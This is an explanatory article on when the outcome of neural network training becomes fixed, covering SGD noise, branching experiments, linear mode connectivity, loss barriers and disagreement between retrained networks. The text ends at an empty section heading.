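# When the outcome of neural network training is determined, and when SGD noise stops mattering

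## How randomness enters training, and how two trained networks are compared

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training searches for values that make the function do a job well, such as naming the object in a photograph. Chance enters this search at several points, so two runs with the same network design, data and settings can end with different networks.

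Researchers disagree about when in a training run those choices stop affecting the result. Some think a short early stretch settles the outcome and later chance events hardly matter. Others think randomness keeps shaping the network through most of the run. A third group doubts that randomness ever selects between different solutions, and holds that it changes the path of training but not what the network learns. The answer affects whether an engineer who has deleted most of a network's adjustable values can retrain the rest from an early saved copy, and how far anyone can expect a training result to repeat. Some of the disagreement is about terms, since "the same outcome" has at least three meanings in this literature and "noise matters" has two.

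### What happens in a training run

Training adjusts the network's weights. ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in this research, has about 274,000 of them. A network's weights are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training traces a path through this weight space, and a straight line connects any two networks in it.

The loss is a number that measures how far the network's predictions lie from the correct answers. Error is a cruder measure, the share of examples the network classifies wrongly, and accuracy is the remainder. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Computing the gradient over the whole data set at every step would cost too much, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates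 it from a small random group of examples, the batch:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient over the B examples in the batch)

Here B is the batch size and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. In the worked case in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. (Google reserves the name SGD for batches of a single example. Research on noise uses it for small batches generally.)

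A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) published one for every 100 steps of a language model's training. The weights alone do not determine the rest of the run, so to resume exactly, they also had to store the position in the data stream, including the internal state of a random number generator. Branching experiments study the effect of chance after a given step by resuming training twice from one checkpoint with different data orders.

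### Where the randomness comes from

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists sources of randomness in training. Before training begins, the program initializes the network by drawing each weight at random, often from a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the number of connections into the layer. The draw has to be random because neurons that start out identical receive identical gradients and stay identical.

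The order of the training data is also random. The program shuffles the training set, usually before each epoch, and splits it into batches, so the shuffle determines when each example is used and which other examples share its batch. Many training recipes add data augmentation, which randomly alters each example, for instance by cropping a photograph or flipping it left to right. Some also use dropout, which sets the outputs of randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step.

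The last source of randomness is the arithmetic of graphics processors (GPUs). Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits and round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, while subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A GPU spreads a long sum over many cores. In some operations, whichever core finishes first adds its share first, so the last digits of the sum can differ each time it is computed. Most GPU operations add in a fixed order and repeat exactly, but a few that training uses do not. Software can also switch algorithms between runs. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for a widely used training library, describes an optional feature that times several algorithms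 for the same operation and keeps the fastest one, which may change between runs on the same machine.

Experimenters can control most of this randomness with seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. If each source has its own seed, they can vary one source while holding the others constant and see its effect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) points out that if the augmentation seed is fixed and the order seed varies, the network sees exactly the same set of altered images in a different order. Variation in GPU rounding has no seed, so Summers and Dinneen could only switch it off, which slowed the library they tested by roughly 15%.

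Even then, training repeats exactly only on the same kind of machine. Donaghy and colleagues separate determinism (the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware). Reproducibility is much harder, partly because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU round differently and also generate different random numbers from the same seed.

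*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) sorts all of these into algorithmic sources, which the designer of the training method includes deliberately, and implementation sources, which come from the hardware and software. The term SGD noise is narrower than either category. It means the randomness from the order of the data, its grouping into batches and its augmentation, which is close to how Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) use it in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. It excludes initialization, which matters for questions about timing. A run draws its initialization once, at step zero, but SGD noise enters at every step, so an experimenter can redraw the SGD noise, but not the initialization, partway through a run and see whether the result still changes.

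### The noise sample and the noise level

The claim "SGD noise matters" can mean two things. One is that the noise sample, the particular random draw a run gets, affects the outcome, so another shuffle of the data would have produced a different network. The other is that the noise level, the strength of the noise, affects the outcome, so making every step noisier or quieter would produce different networks.

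Batch size and learning rate mainly set the level. A batch gradient is an average over B examples, and the variance of its error shrinks in proportion to 1/B. The learning rate then multiplies whatever error remains. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, combine the two in a noise scale,

g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

where N is the number of training examples. Take 50,000 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of 128. The noise scale is about 39. Doubling the batch brings it down to about 19, and doubling the learning rate as well brings it back to 39. If the batch is the entire training set, g is zero, and shuffling has nothing left to change.

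Only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters because SGD approximates a continuous random process in which the two never appear separately. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) argues that runs with equal ratios follow approximately the same dynamics as long as this approximation holds. According to *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), it holds only when the learning rate is well below a critical value. With large batches, the best learning rate approaches that value, and the curvature of the loss then governs training instead of the noise.

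Whether the level of SGD noise matters and whether the particular sample of noise matters can have opposite answers. Suppose every run with a batch of 128 ended in one region of weight space and every run with a batch of 8,192 ended in another. The noise level would then determine the region, and the sample would have no effect on it. Now suppose that runs scatter over many regions whatever the batch size, with the same average accuracy everywhere. The sample then determines where a run lands, and the level has no important effect. So if large batches hurt accuracy, we can't infer much about whether another shuffle would have changed the network. Nor can we infer much about the effect of batch size from finding that another shuffle changes the network.

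The noise level also changes within a run. Many recipes cut the learning rate tenfold at set points late in training, which by the formula above also cuts g tenfold. Late noise is then weaker than early noise, regardless of how settled the network is.

### Same accuracy, same answers, same region

The loosest sense of "the same outcome" is the same accuracy. Accuracy varies from seed to seed even when nothing of substance has changed, so a gap between two single runs is weak evidence that their training methods differ. Coakley and Gundersen treat a model's performance as a distribution and run each experiment with 100 seeds. By this standard, two training methods count as equal when their distributions match.

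In a stricter sense, two networks are the same if they give the same answer on each example. The measure for this is disagreement, the share of test examples on which their answers differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) calls such differences between runs "churn".

Accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree. If their errors are 8% and 9%, they agree wherever both are right, so they can differ on at most 17% of examples. They must differ on at least 1%, because their error rates differ by that much. If their mistakes were independent, they would disagree on around 16%. Frankle and colleagues note that raw disagreement depends on accuracy, so it can fall as networks improve only because both get more examples right. It is safer to compare disagreement with its maximum. A disagreement of 8% is about half the maximum for this pair, but it is the maximum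 for two networks with 4% error each.

The remaining sense is the same region of weight space. Plain distance between the two sets of weights is a poor test, since, as Frankle and colleagues note, it has no necessary relationship to how similarly the networks behave. What they examine instead is the ground in between. Take two trained networks with weights W1 and W2, and for each a between 0 and 1 build the network aW1 + (1−a)W2, mixing the two weight by weight. Each mixture is a new network that nobody trained, and one can test it like any other. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the mean error of the two ends:

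barrier = max over a of E(aW1 + (1−a)W2) − ½[E(W1) + E(W2)]

Suppose the two networks at the ends of the line have errors of 8% and 9%, with a mean of 8.5%. If error peaks at 90% along the line, the barrier is 81.5 points, and on a ten-class task the interpolated network at that peak does no better than random guessing. If error peaks at 9.2%, the barrier is 0.7 points.

Frankle and colleagues test 30 evenly spaced values of a and count a barrier below 2 points as zero, in which case the two networks are linearly connected. A checkpoint is stable to SGD noise if its copies end up linearly connected regardless of the noise sample each one gets. The path has to be straight for the test to distinguish between pairs of networks, because earlier work had found curved paths of constant loss between networks from different initializations, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths between all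 the networks they examined.

A basin here is a region of low loss in which every pair of networks is linearly connected. Showing that A connects to B and B to C does not show that A and C are in the same basin. In a crescent-shaped valley, for example, the straight lines from a network in the middle to each tip may stay at low loss while the line between the tips crosses a region of high loss.

### Two ways to compute a barrier

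Papers use different formulas for the barrier, and the choice matters when the barrier is small. *BUMP* (2026) keeps the mean of the two endpoints but uses loss instead of error, and it restricts the definition to networks with about equal losses. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) also uses loss, but at each a it subtracts the linear interpolation between the two endpoint losses instead of their mean.

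In the example above, if the 9.2% peak is at a = 0.1, close to the 9% network, the ramp is at 8.9% there. If the error is furthest above the ramp at that point, the ramp version gives a barrier of 0.3 points, while the mean version gives 0.7. The mean version is always at least half the difference between the two networks' errors, here 0.5 points, even when error changes linearly from one network to the other. Most of the 0.7 points therefore comes from that difference, not from error rising above the ramp.

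The choice between loss and error matters more. Loss depends on how confident the network is, while error depends only on which label gets the highest probability. A network that puts 90% probability on the correct label has a loss of 0.11 on that example (the negative logarithm of 0.9). At 60% the loss is 0.51, although with two labels the network still gives the correct answer. Mixed networks can be underconfident in this way, which creates a loss barrier where there is no error barrier. Ito and colleagues rescale the outputs to correct for confidence before measuring the loss, and they count a pair as connected if the barrier then vanishes.

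### Why the senses come apart

Two networks that give the same answers on a test set have the same accuracy on it, but two networks with the same accuracy can answer differently, for example by each misclassifying a different set of 800 images out of 10,000. Linear connection limits how much two networks' accuracies can differ if the barrier is measured from the mean of the two networks' errors. In that case, a barrier below 2 percentage points means their accuracies differ by less than 4 points.

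Two networks can give identical answers and still lie in different regions of weight space. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged but moves the weights to a different point, possibly separated from the first by a high loss barrier. Two runs might therefore differ by little more than the order of their neurons.

Two networks can also share a region and still give different answers, because error counts how many images a network misses, regardless of which ones. Along the line from W1 to W2, the mixture can start getting 300 images right that W1 missed while it starts missing 300 others at the same rate, so the error curve stays flat. The barrier is then zero, yet the networks disagree on at least 600 images. Requiring nearly constant outputs is much stricter than requiring low loss along the whole line, which is all a basin needs.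 *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies regions that meet the stricter condition. These are sets of weights, closed under mixing, in which the network's outputs on a given data set stay within a small tolerance of fixed values.

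## The view that the outcome is settled early in training

On this view, training is unstable for a short stretch, when reshuffling the data would send the network to a different basin, and then stable for the rest of the run, when every shuffle leads to the same basin. Most of the argument comes from two 2020 papers. Both are about image classifiers, and they share two authors, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, so they are not fully independent evidence. Frankle and colleagues conclude that from an early point on "the outcome of optimization is determined to a linearly connected region". Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, describe the first few epochs as chaotic and hold that these epochs determine which basin the network ends up in.

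### The branching experiment

Comparing two finished networks can show that chance made a difference, but not when. To get at the timing, Frankle and colleagues let two runs share their randomness up to a chosen step. They initialize a network and train it for k steps on one noise sample, which gives a checkpoint W_k. They copy the checkpoint and train both copies to the last step, T, each with its own data order and augmentations:

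copy 1 = train(W_k, noise sample u1, from step k to step T)

copy 2 = train(W_k, noise sample u2, from step k to step T)

They then measure the barrier between the finished copies, call the checkpoint stable if the barrier is under 2 percentage points, and repeat the procedure with another k.

Both copies have the same history before step k, so apart from rounding differences in the hardware, any barrier must come from noise after step k. The copies share only their starting weights at k = 0, and by k = T they are the same network, so the barrier is zero. Stability must therefore appear by step T, and the experiment measures how early it does.

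The 2-point allowance covers measurement noise and matches the rise in error that earlier researchers had accepted along curved paths connecting networks. For each k, the barrier is averaged over nine combinations, from three initializations with three data orders each. "Stable" therefore means stable on average, and an occasional pair may have a higher barrier.

### When the networks become stable

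The paper covers five standard networks. LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights, is trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. ResNet-20 and the much larger VGG-16, with 14.7 million weights, sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 sort the more than one million photographs of ImageNet into 1,000 classes.

Only LeNet is stable at initialization, with error rising by less than a percentage point along the line between two copies. For the other four networks, it rises to the level of random guessing, so a different shuffle is enough to put copies with the same starting weights in different basins. As k increases, the barrier shrinks, and all five networks become stable well before the end of training.

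| Network | Data | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | initialization | 0% | chance level | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 1,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | iteration 2,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | about 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | about 55% | about 24% |

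CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 2,000 iterations with batches of 128 are about five epochs out of roughly 160. The experimenters tried a limited set of values of k, so each entry gives the earliest tested step at which the barrier was low enough. The true onset may be somewhat earlier.

The network becomes stable early in training if we count steps, certainly on CIFAR-10, but much less early if we measure accuracy. ResNet-20 starts at 90% error, the rate for guessing among ten classes, and is down to about 25% when it becomes stable. By then it has made around 80% of its total improvement. The corresponding figure for ResNet-50 is about 60%. So the basin is settled after the network has made most of its improvement, which takes few steps because error falls fastest at the start.

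When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 become stable, they are still closer in weight space to their initial weights than to their final ones, whereas the two ImageNet networks are already closer to their final weights when they become stable.

Frankle and colleagues also interpolated between the two copies at every epoch, not only at the end, to check whether stable copies stay connected throughout training. Copies of ResNet-20 that branch at iteration 2,000 are linearly connected at each epoch of the remaining run, so they do not drift into separate basins and later come back together. Copies that branch at initialization separate quickly. Error on the line between them rises to about the level of random guessing, which is close to its maximum, so the barrier can grow only as fast as the copies' own error falls.

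### Two checks on the result

Copies that branch later have less time to grow apart, so the barrier might shrink with k only because they train for fewer steps on different noise. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy for the full T steps after branching, whatever the value of k, and restarted the learning rate schedule. If the shorter training time had produced the stability, the extra steps should have brought the barrier back, but the curves for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable with and without them.

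Frankle and colleagues report the control only for the two CIFAR-10 networks. The objection was never strong for those networks, because a copy that branches at iteration 2,000 of 63,000 loses only 3% of its training time. They don't report the control for ResNet-50, where a copy that branches at epoch 18 loses 20%.

The other check measures the barrier in training error instead of test error, which the table uses. For the three smaller networks, this gives essentially the same barrier and the same point of stability. On ImageNet, the barrier in training error is slightly higher at every k, so ResNet-50 becomes stable later than epoch 18, and Inception-v3 does not become stable at any branch point the paper examines. This weakens the ImageNet result, because a basin is a feature of the surface that training descends, which is defined by the training images. The 16% and 20% are best read as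 lower bounds on when these networks become stable.

Frankle and colleagues devised the experiment largely to explain why some pruned networks retrain successfully and others don't. The section on rewinding covers that question.

### The chaotic first epochs

Fort and colleagues ran the same kind of branching experiment on ResNet-20, with CIFAR-10 and with CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. They repeated it with a wider ResNet and a small convolutional network. For ResNet-20, the barrier between the copies drops to zero when they branch two to three epochs into training or later.

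The figure in the paper's abstract, "two to three epochs", is more exact than the evidence behind it. One passage in the main text puts the barrier near zero within two to five epochs. The appendix puts the decisive point at around one epoch in one place, around ten epochs in another, and 1 to 10% of training elsewhere. All of these are early, since the runs last 100 to 200 epochs, and the five epochs that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20 fall within the same range.

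To picture the result, Fort and colleagues computed the test error across the plane in weight space that passes through the checkpoint and the two finished copies. When the copies branch early, the plane has two separate areas of low error with high error between them. Copies that branch late both lie in the same low-error area.

### The neural tangent kernel

Alongside the barrier, Fort and colleagues tracked a quantity called the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example changes a network's output on another. Suppose training takes a small step to improve the network's answer on a photograph of a cat. The step changes the weights, and so it also changes the answers on every other photograph. For each pair of examples, the kernel records how strongly a step on one moves the output on the other. Formally,

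kernel(x, x′) = J(x) · J(x′)ᵀ

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on x with respect to every weight. The entry is large when improving x and improving x′ call for similar changes to the weights.

With a very small learning rate, the kernel and the current errors determine how the outputs change next. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays constant, as *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) recounts in its background section. Training then amounts to fitting the data with a fixed measure of similarity between examples, which makes the mathematics simple. In real networks the kernel changes, because the derivatives depend on the weights. For example, the toy network f(x) = a·b·x has derivatives b·x and a·x with respect to its weights a and b, so its kernel is (a² + b²)·x·x′. If training moves the weights from a = 1 and b = 2 to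 a = 1.5 and b = 2.5, the factor a² + b² rises from 5 to 8.5.

To measure how much the kernel changes, Fort and colleagues compute it on the same examples at two points in training. The distance between the two kernels is one minus the cosine similarity of the resulting tables of numbers, so a kernel that has only been scaled up, as in the toy network, counts as unchanged. They divide the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart by that gap to get the speed of change, which they call the kernel velocity.

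The kernel changes quickly during the first epochs, then slows to a low but nonzero rate at about the same branch point where the barrier between copies vanishes. Late cuts in the learning rate could by themselves slow the kernel, so Fort and colleagues repeated the measurement with a constant learning rate and found the same pattern.

There is a mathematical reason to expect the two events together. If the outputs depended linearly on the weights throughout the region in which the copies move, mixing the weights of two copies would mix their outputs in the same proportions. The usual training loss is a convex function of the outputs, so the loss of the mixture could not be higher than the same mixture of the two losses, and there could be no barrier on the line between the copies. Such linearity goes with a constant kernel and is absent when the kernel changes rapidly.

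Fort and colleagues tested how close to linear the later training is. They trained a network normally up to some epoch, froze the kernel there, and finished with the linear approximation. Freezing the kernel at initialization gave poor results, and freezing it after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of that. Freezing it between epochs 30 and 90 of 200 roughly matched a network trained normally throughout. They also compared the frozen-kernel version with ordinary training at a very low learning rate, 0.001 instead of 0.1. Ordinary training did better only when the switch came in the first few epochs, and this advantage disappeared along with the barrier.

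After the first epochs, training is close to linear at low learning rates but not at normal ones, where freezing the kernel at epoch 5 hurts performance. The argument that linear training produces no barrier therefore applies only approximately to the runs that people care about. The slowing of the kernel and the disappearance of the barrier are strongly correlated in time, but this does not establish that the first causes the second.

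*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes another reason why the sensitive stretch ends. SGD noise is weaker where the loss surface is flatter, so it weakens as training moves into flatter regions. Eventually the run stops jumping between competing valleys and stays in one. In this account, the sensitive stretch ends because the noise level falls, but the particular noise sample could still determine which valley a run stays in.

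### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly treated the result as established. *Model Merging* (2026), on methods for combining trained networks, restates it as background, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the branching experiment as a basic way to analyse a training run. A few groups have also repeated the experiment.

Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained copies of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the same data order up to a chosen epoch and different orders afterwards. The loss along the straight line between the copies' final weights fell rapidly as the split was moved later in training. ResNet-110 showed the same behaviour on CIFAR-100.

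Di Carlo and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss along the line, meaning how sharply the loss bends in its steepest direction. The curvature rises between the two copies, even at branch points where the loss itself barely rises. They argue that this rise in curvature can keep networks apart without a loss barrier. Noise makes the weights jitter, and jitter raises the loss more where the curvature is high, so on average the weights drift towards flatter regions. In their toy model, the resulting push is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, the same ratio that sets the noise scale. When they restricted training to a curved low-loss path between two independently trained networks, the weights moved back towards the ends, faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates. For copies from one checkpoint, they measured only the curvature along the line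 and did not test the push. If the push operates there too, the copies may settle in different parts of one basin, and the vanishing barrier would mark only the point where the choice of basin is settled.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) repeated the branching experiment on ResNet-20 as a baseline for studying single small changes to the weights, which a later section covers. It measured the barrier in training loss and used a different form of normalization inside the network. Separate noise from the branch point onwards produced barriers at least as high as a single change of comparable size at that point. *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation* (2025) also found that the full versions of small networks were unstable to the order of the data at initialization, on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class portion of ImageNet.

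Later work supports the kernel result only in part. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, used the training settings of Frankle and colleagues and found that the kernel changed rapidly until about iteration 2,000 and more slowly afterwards. In the slower phase it kept moving but stayed within a narrow range of directions, and its distance from the kernel at iteration 2,000 rose at first and then levelled off. This agrees with the steady velocity that Fort and colleagues saw, since the kernel can keep moving at a constant speed within a small region. Later switches to the frozen-kernel approximation generally gave better test accuracy, with clear gains after iteration 2,000, so the slow phase still improves the network. Zhou, Yang and colleagues also show one case in which the kernel keeps evolving without two distinct phases, which contradicts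 Fort and colleagues' claim that their picture of training is universal.

In a longer study by the same group, *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the kernel with a direct measure of sensitivity. They made a tiny change to the weights at different moments in training and looked for the point after which it no longer had much effect. On ResNet-20 this point fell between iterations 100 and 500, and the kernel settled in the same range. On VGG-16 it fell at about iteration 2,500. Frankle and colleagues had found the opposite order, with VGG-16 settling at iteration 1,000 and ResNet-20 at 2,000. The two experiments disturb training in different ways, so the numbers need not match. Still, the reversal suggests that the exact step depends heavily on the method and settings, although the change comes early across the studies.

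The strength of the SGD noise also affects when a network becomes stable. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies of one initialization on separate halves of a data set. On MNIST, ResNets trained with small batches and large learning rates ended with a barrier between them. Larger batches or smaller learning rates shrank the barrier until the copies were linearly connected. They report the same trend for other architectures when the copies differ in their noise samples. With weak enough noise, some networks can be stable from their first step. The point of stability therefore depends on the data and training recipe as well as the network, so "3% of training" is not a fixed property of ResNet-20.

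These repetitions use small image datasets, mainly CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. None of them covers ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 on the full ImageNet, where the 2020 figures fell latest in training and were least certain.

### A fixed basin leaves the weights and the answers open

The early-settling view holds only that runs continued from the same stable checkpoint end in the same basin. It does not cover a second run that starts from the same initial weights but uses a different data order in its first epochs. That run has its own checkpoints and can end in another basin, so on this view the early noise selects the basin.

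The claim is compatible with copies from a stable checkpoint ending with different weights. Frankle and colleagues compared the distance between two finished copies with the distance a network covers from initialization to the end of training. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, copies that branch at the first stable step finish more than half that distance apart. The figure is about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. The distance between copies shrinks steadily as the branch point moves later, without an abrupt change at the step where the barrier vanishes. The basins are wide, and a copy's final position within one still depends on its noise sample.

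The two 2020 papers differ on whether the copies give the same answers. Frankle and colleagues counted the test images that the two copies classify differently. For unpruned networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this count barely changes with the branch point, apart from a gradual decline at the latest branch points in some variants, and it is unrelated to the barrier. The copies disagree about as often when they lie in the same basin as when they lie in different ones.

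Fort and colleagues found that disagreement does fall. They divide it by the disagreement that two networks with the same error rates would show if their mistakes were independent. With error rates p and p′ and K classes, that is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + p·p′·(K − 2)/(K − 1)

For the networks with 8% and 9% error in the previous section, this comes to about 16%, so a disagreement of 8% would score 0.5. A score of 1 means that the mistakes are unrelated. As the branch point moves through the first epochs, the score drops along with the barrier. With a constant learning rate over 200 epochs, it kept falling at later branch points, after the barrier had reached zero. The same paper elsewhere describes the score as level after the early drop, so the later decline is less certain than the early one. Even late copies still disagree by an amount the paper calls non-negligible.

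The scaling probably doesn't explain the difference between the papers. If copies finish with similar accuracy wherever they branch, the divisor hardly changes, so a falling score means a falling count. In both papers, though, copies that share a basin still disagree a good deal.

Hepburn and colleagues compared the mistakes of ResNets and VGG networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10. Two networks from one basin gave the same wrong answer on about 20% of test images, against about 11% for networks from different initializations. Same-basin networks were both wrong but gave different answers on about 4% of images, against about 8% for the others. The comparison exaggerates the similarity within a basin, because the same-basin networks were mixtures taken from the line between two trained networks, and neighbouring mixtures are bound to resemble each other. Networks in one basin may well share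 more mistakes than networks from separate basins, but they are still different classifiers. Kwok and colleagues found that copies with no barrier between them also differed in the activity of their last layers.

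## The view that randomness keeps shaping the network through most of training

Copies that branch from a stable checkpoint end in the same basin but still classify many test images differently. Researchers who compare predictions instead of loss barriers find no early step after which randomness stops mattering. In their experiments, the effect of later noise shrinks gradually, and much of it remains halfway through training. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found this in image classifiers, and Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo found it in small language models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026).

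### One source of randomness at a time

Researchers had usually attributed the differences between runs to initialization. To test this, Summers and Dinneen trained ResNet-14, a 14-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, reaching about 90% accuracy. They trained seven sets of 100 networks. The networks within each set differed only in initialization, data order, augmentation, GPU rounding, or one of three combinations of these. Another 100 networks differed only in one bit of one weight.

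| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The two combinations missing from the table gave standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.22 points, with disagreement of 10.6% and 10.7%. The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 to 0.02 points, so most of the gaps between rows are too small to be meaningful. Other measures of how much the networks differ, such as the accuracy gained by averaging the outputs of two networks, were also nearly the same for every source of randomness.

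The four sources of randomness together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, barely more than the 0.22 to 0.25 points each gave alone. If their contributions were independent, their variances would add, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. Any one source therefore produces nearly all the variation that this network and training recipe allow.

The observed disagreement of 10.6% is a little over half the maximum for two networks with 10% error each. The level depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, it was about 20% for a 6-layer ResNet and under 5% for an 18-layer one. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet reached 21%. A small recurrent language model trained on newspaper text disagreed with its reruns on 17% of predictions, whether the runs differed in initialization or in dropout and similar random operations.

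Some studies find that one source of randomness matters more than another. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes two conflicting results from 2021. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that fixing the initialization reduced disagreement between runs but fixing the data order did not, while Bouthillier and colleagues found that data order had the larger effect.

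### A change of one bit

To explain why such different sources have the same effect, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce the full variation. They picked one weight in the first layer at random, changed its last bit before training, and kept everything else identical, including the order of the data and the rounding. The weights are 32-bit numbers, and changing the last bit alters a weight by the smallest amount the format allows. In their example, this changes a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

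In one pair of runs, the two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 points after the first epoch, 2.33 points after the second and 10.42 points after the third. Their final accuracies were close, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks remained different. Across 100 runs with a different weight altered each time, two networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, as much as if they had started from unrelated random weights.

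This explains the table, because every source of randomness changes the weights by at least one bit at some point, and training amplifies that change until the networks differ by the same amount whichever source caused it. Fixing every seed without also controlling GPU rounding therefore barely improves consistency.

The amplification depends on the model and dataset. In a linear model, with no hidden layer, the one-bit change altered no test predictions. The loss of such a model is convex, so training moves toward the same minimum from any starting point. With one fully connected hidden layer, the change produced nearly the full effect, 23% disagreement compared with 25% when all sources of randomness were active. It produced about half the full effect with one convolutional hidden layer, and also on MNIST. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reproduces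 the one-bit result but finds that it depends on how long training lasts.

The experiment shows that a tiny change at the first step can produce the full variation between runs, but it doesn't show whether ordinary noise later in training could do the same.

### Switching the randomness on later

Summers and Dinneen tested whether randomness matters only early in training. They trained 100 networks with every source of randomness fixed for the first N epochs, then let one source vary for the rest of training. If only early randomness mattered, the networks would end up nearly alike when N was large.

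Variation was almost as large when the randomness began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start of training, and it fell only gradually as the randomness began later. Fifty epochs is 10% of the run, well past the 3% at which ResNet-20 becomes stable in the 2020 branching experiments. The researchers concluded that the beginning of training is not particularly sensitive to randomness.

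The curve shows the standard deviation of accuracy, however, and not disagreement, and the two fall at different rates. Suppose that across many runs, each test image has its own probability e of being misclassified, and that mistakes on different images are independent. With n images,

variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × sum of e(1 − e) over the images

Two runs split on an image, one right and one wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). If D is the share of images on which two runs split in this way, the formula becomes

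variance of accuracy = D / 2n

For ResNet-14, D is slightly below the disagreement of 10.6%, because two networks can also disagree by making different mistakes on the same example. Taking D as 10% and n as 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, in line with what Summers and Dinneen measured. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* also directly supports the independence assumption. Across its 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs of 64 epochs each, the measured standard deviation was 0.149 points, and the formula predicts 0.145. However, runs of 4 epochs vary much more than the formula predicts.

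The spread in accuracy comes mostly from individual images flipping between right and wrong across runs, and it scales with the square root of the number that flip. If disagreement between runs halved, the standard deviation of accuracy would fall by only 29%. A curve of accuracy spread therefore understates how quickly disagreement declines. The experiment still rules out a sharp drop in the first few epochs, but a spread that is "almost as large" at epoch 50 is compatible with a noticeable fall in disagreement.

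### Ensemble spread

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a finer measure than disagreement, which detects only differences in the top answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and two models can differ in these probabilities while ranking the same answer first.

An ensemble is a group of networks whose predictions one combines. The combined prediction usually has a lower loss than the members have on average, because their mistakes partly cancel. The ensemble spread is the size of that improvement:

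spread = mean loss of the members − loss of their pooled prediction

If all the members give the same probabilities, pooling changes nothing and the spread is zero. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly pool by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. Suppose there are two possible continuations, and one model gives them 80% and 20% while another gives them 60% and 40%. The pooled prediction is 71% and 29%. If the first continuation is correct, the members' losses are 0.223 and 0.511, with a mean of 0.367, and the pooled loss is 0.342. The spread is the difference between the mean and pooled losses, 0.025. If the second continuation is correct, all the losses are higher but the spread is still 0.025, because with this kind of pooling it depends only on how far apart the predictions are.

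### A law for shared training

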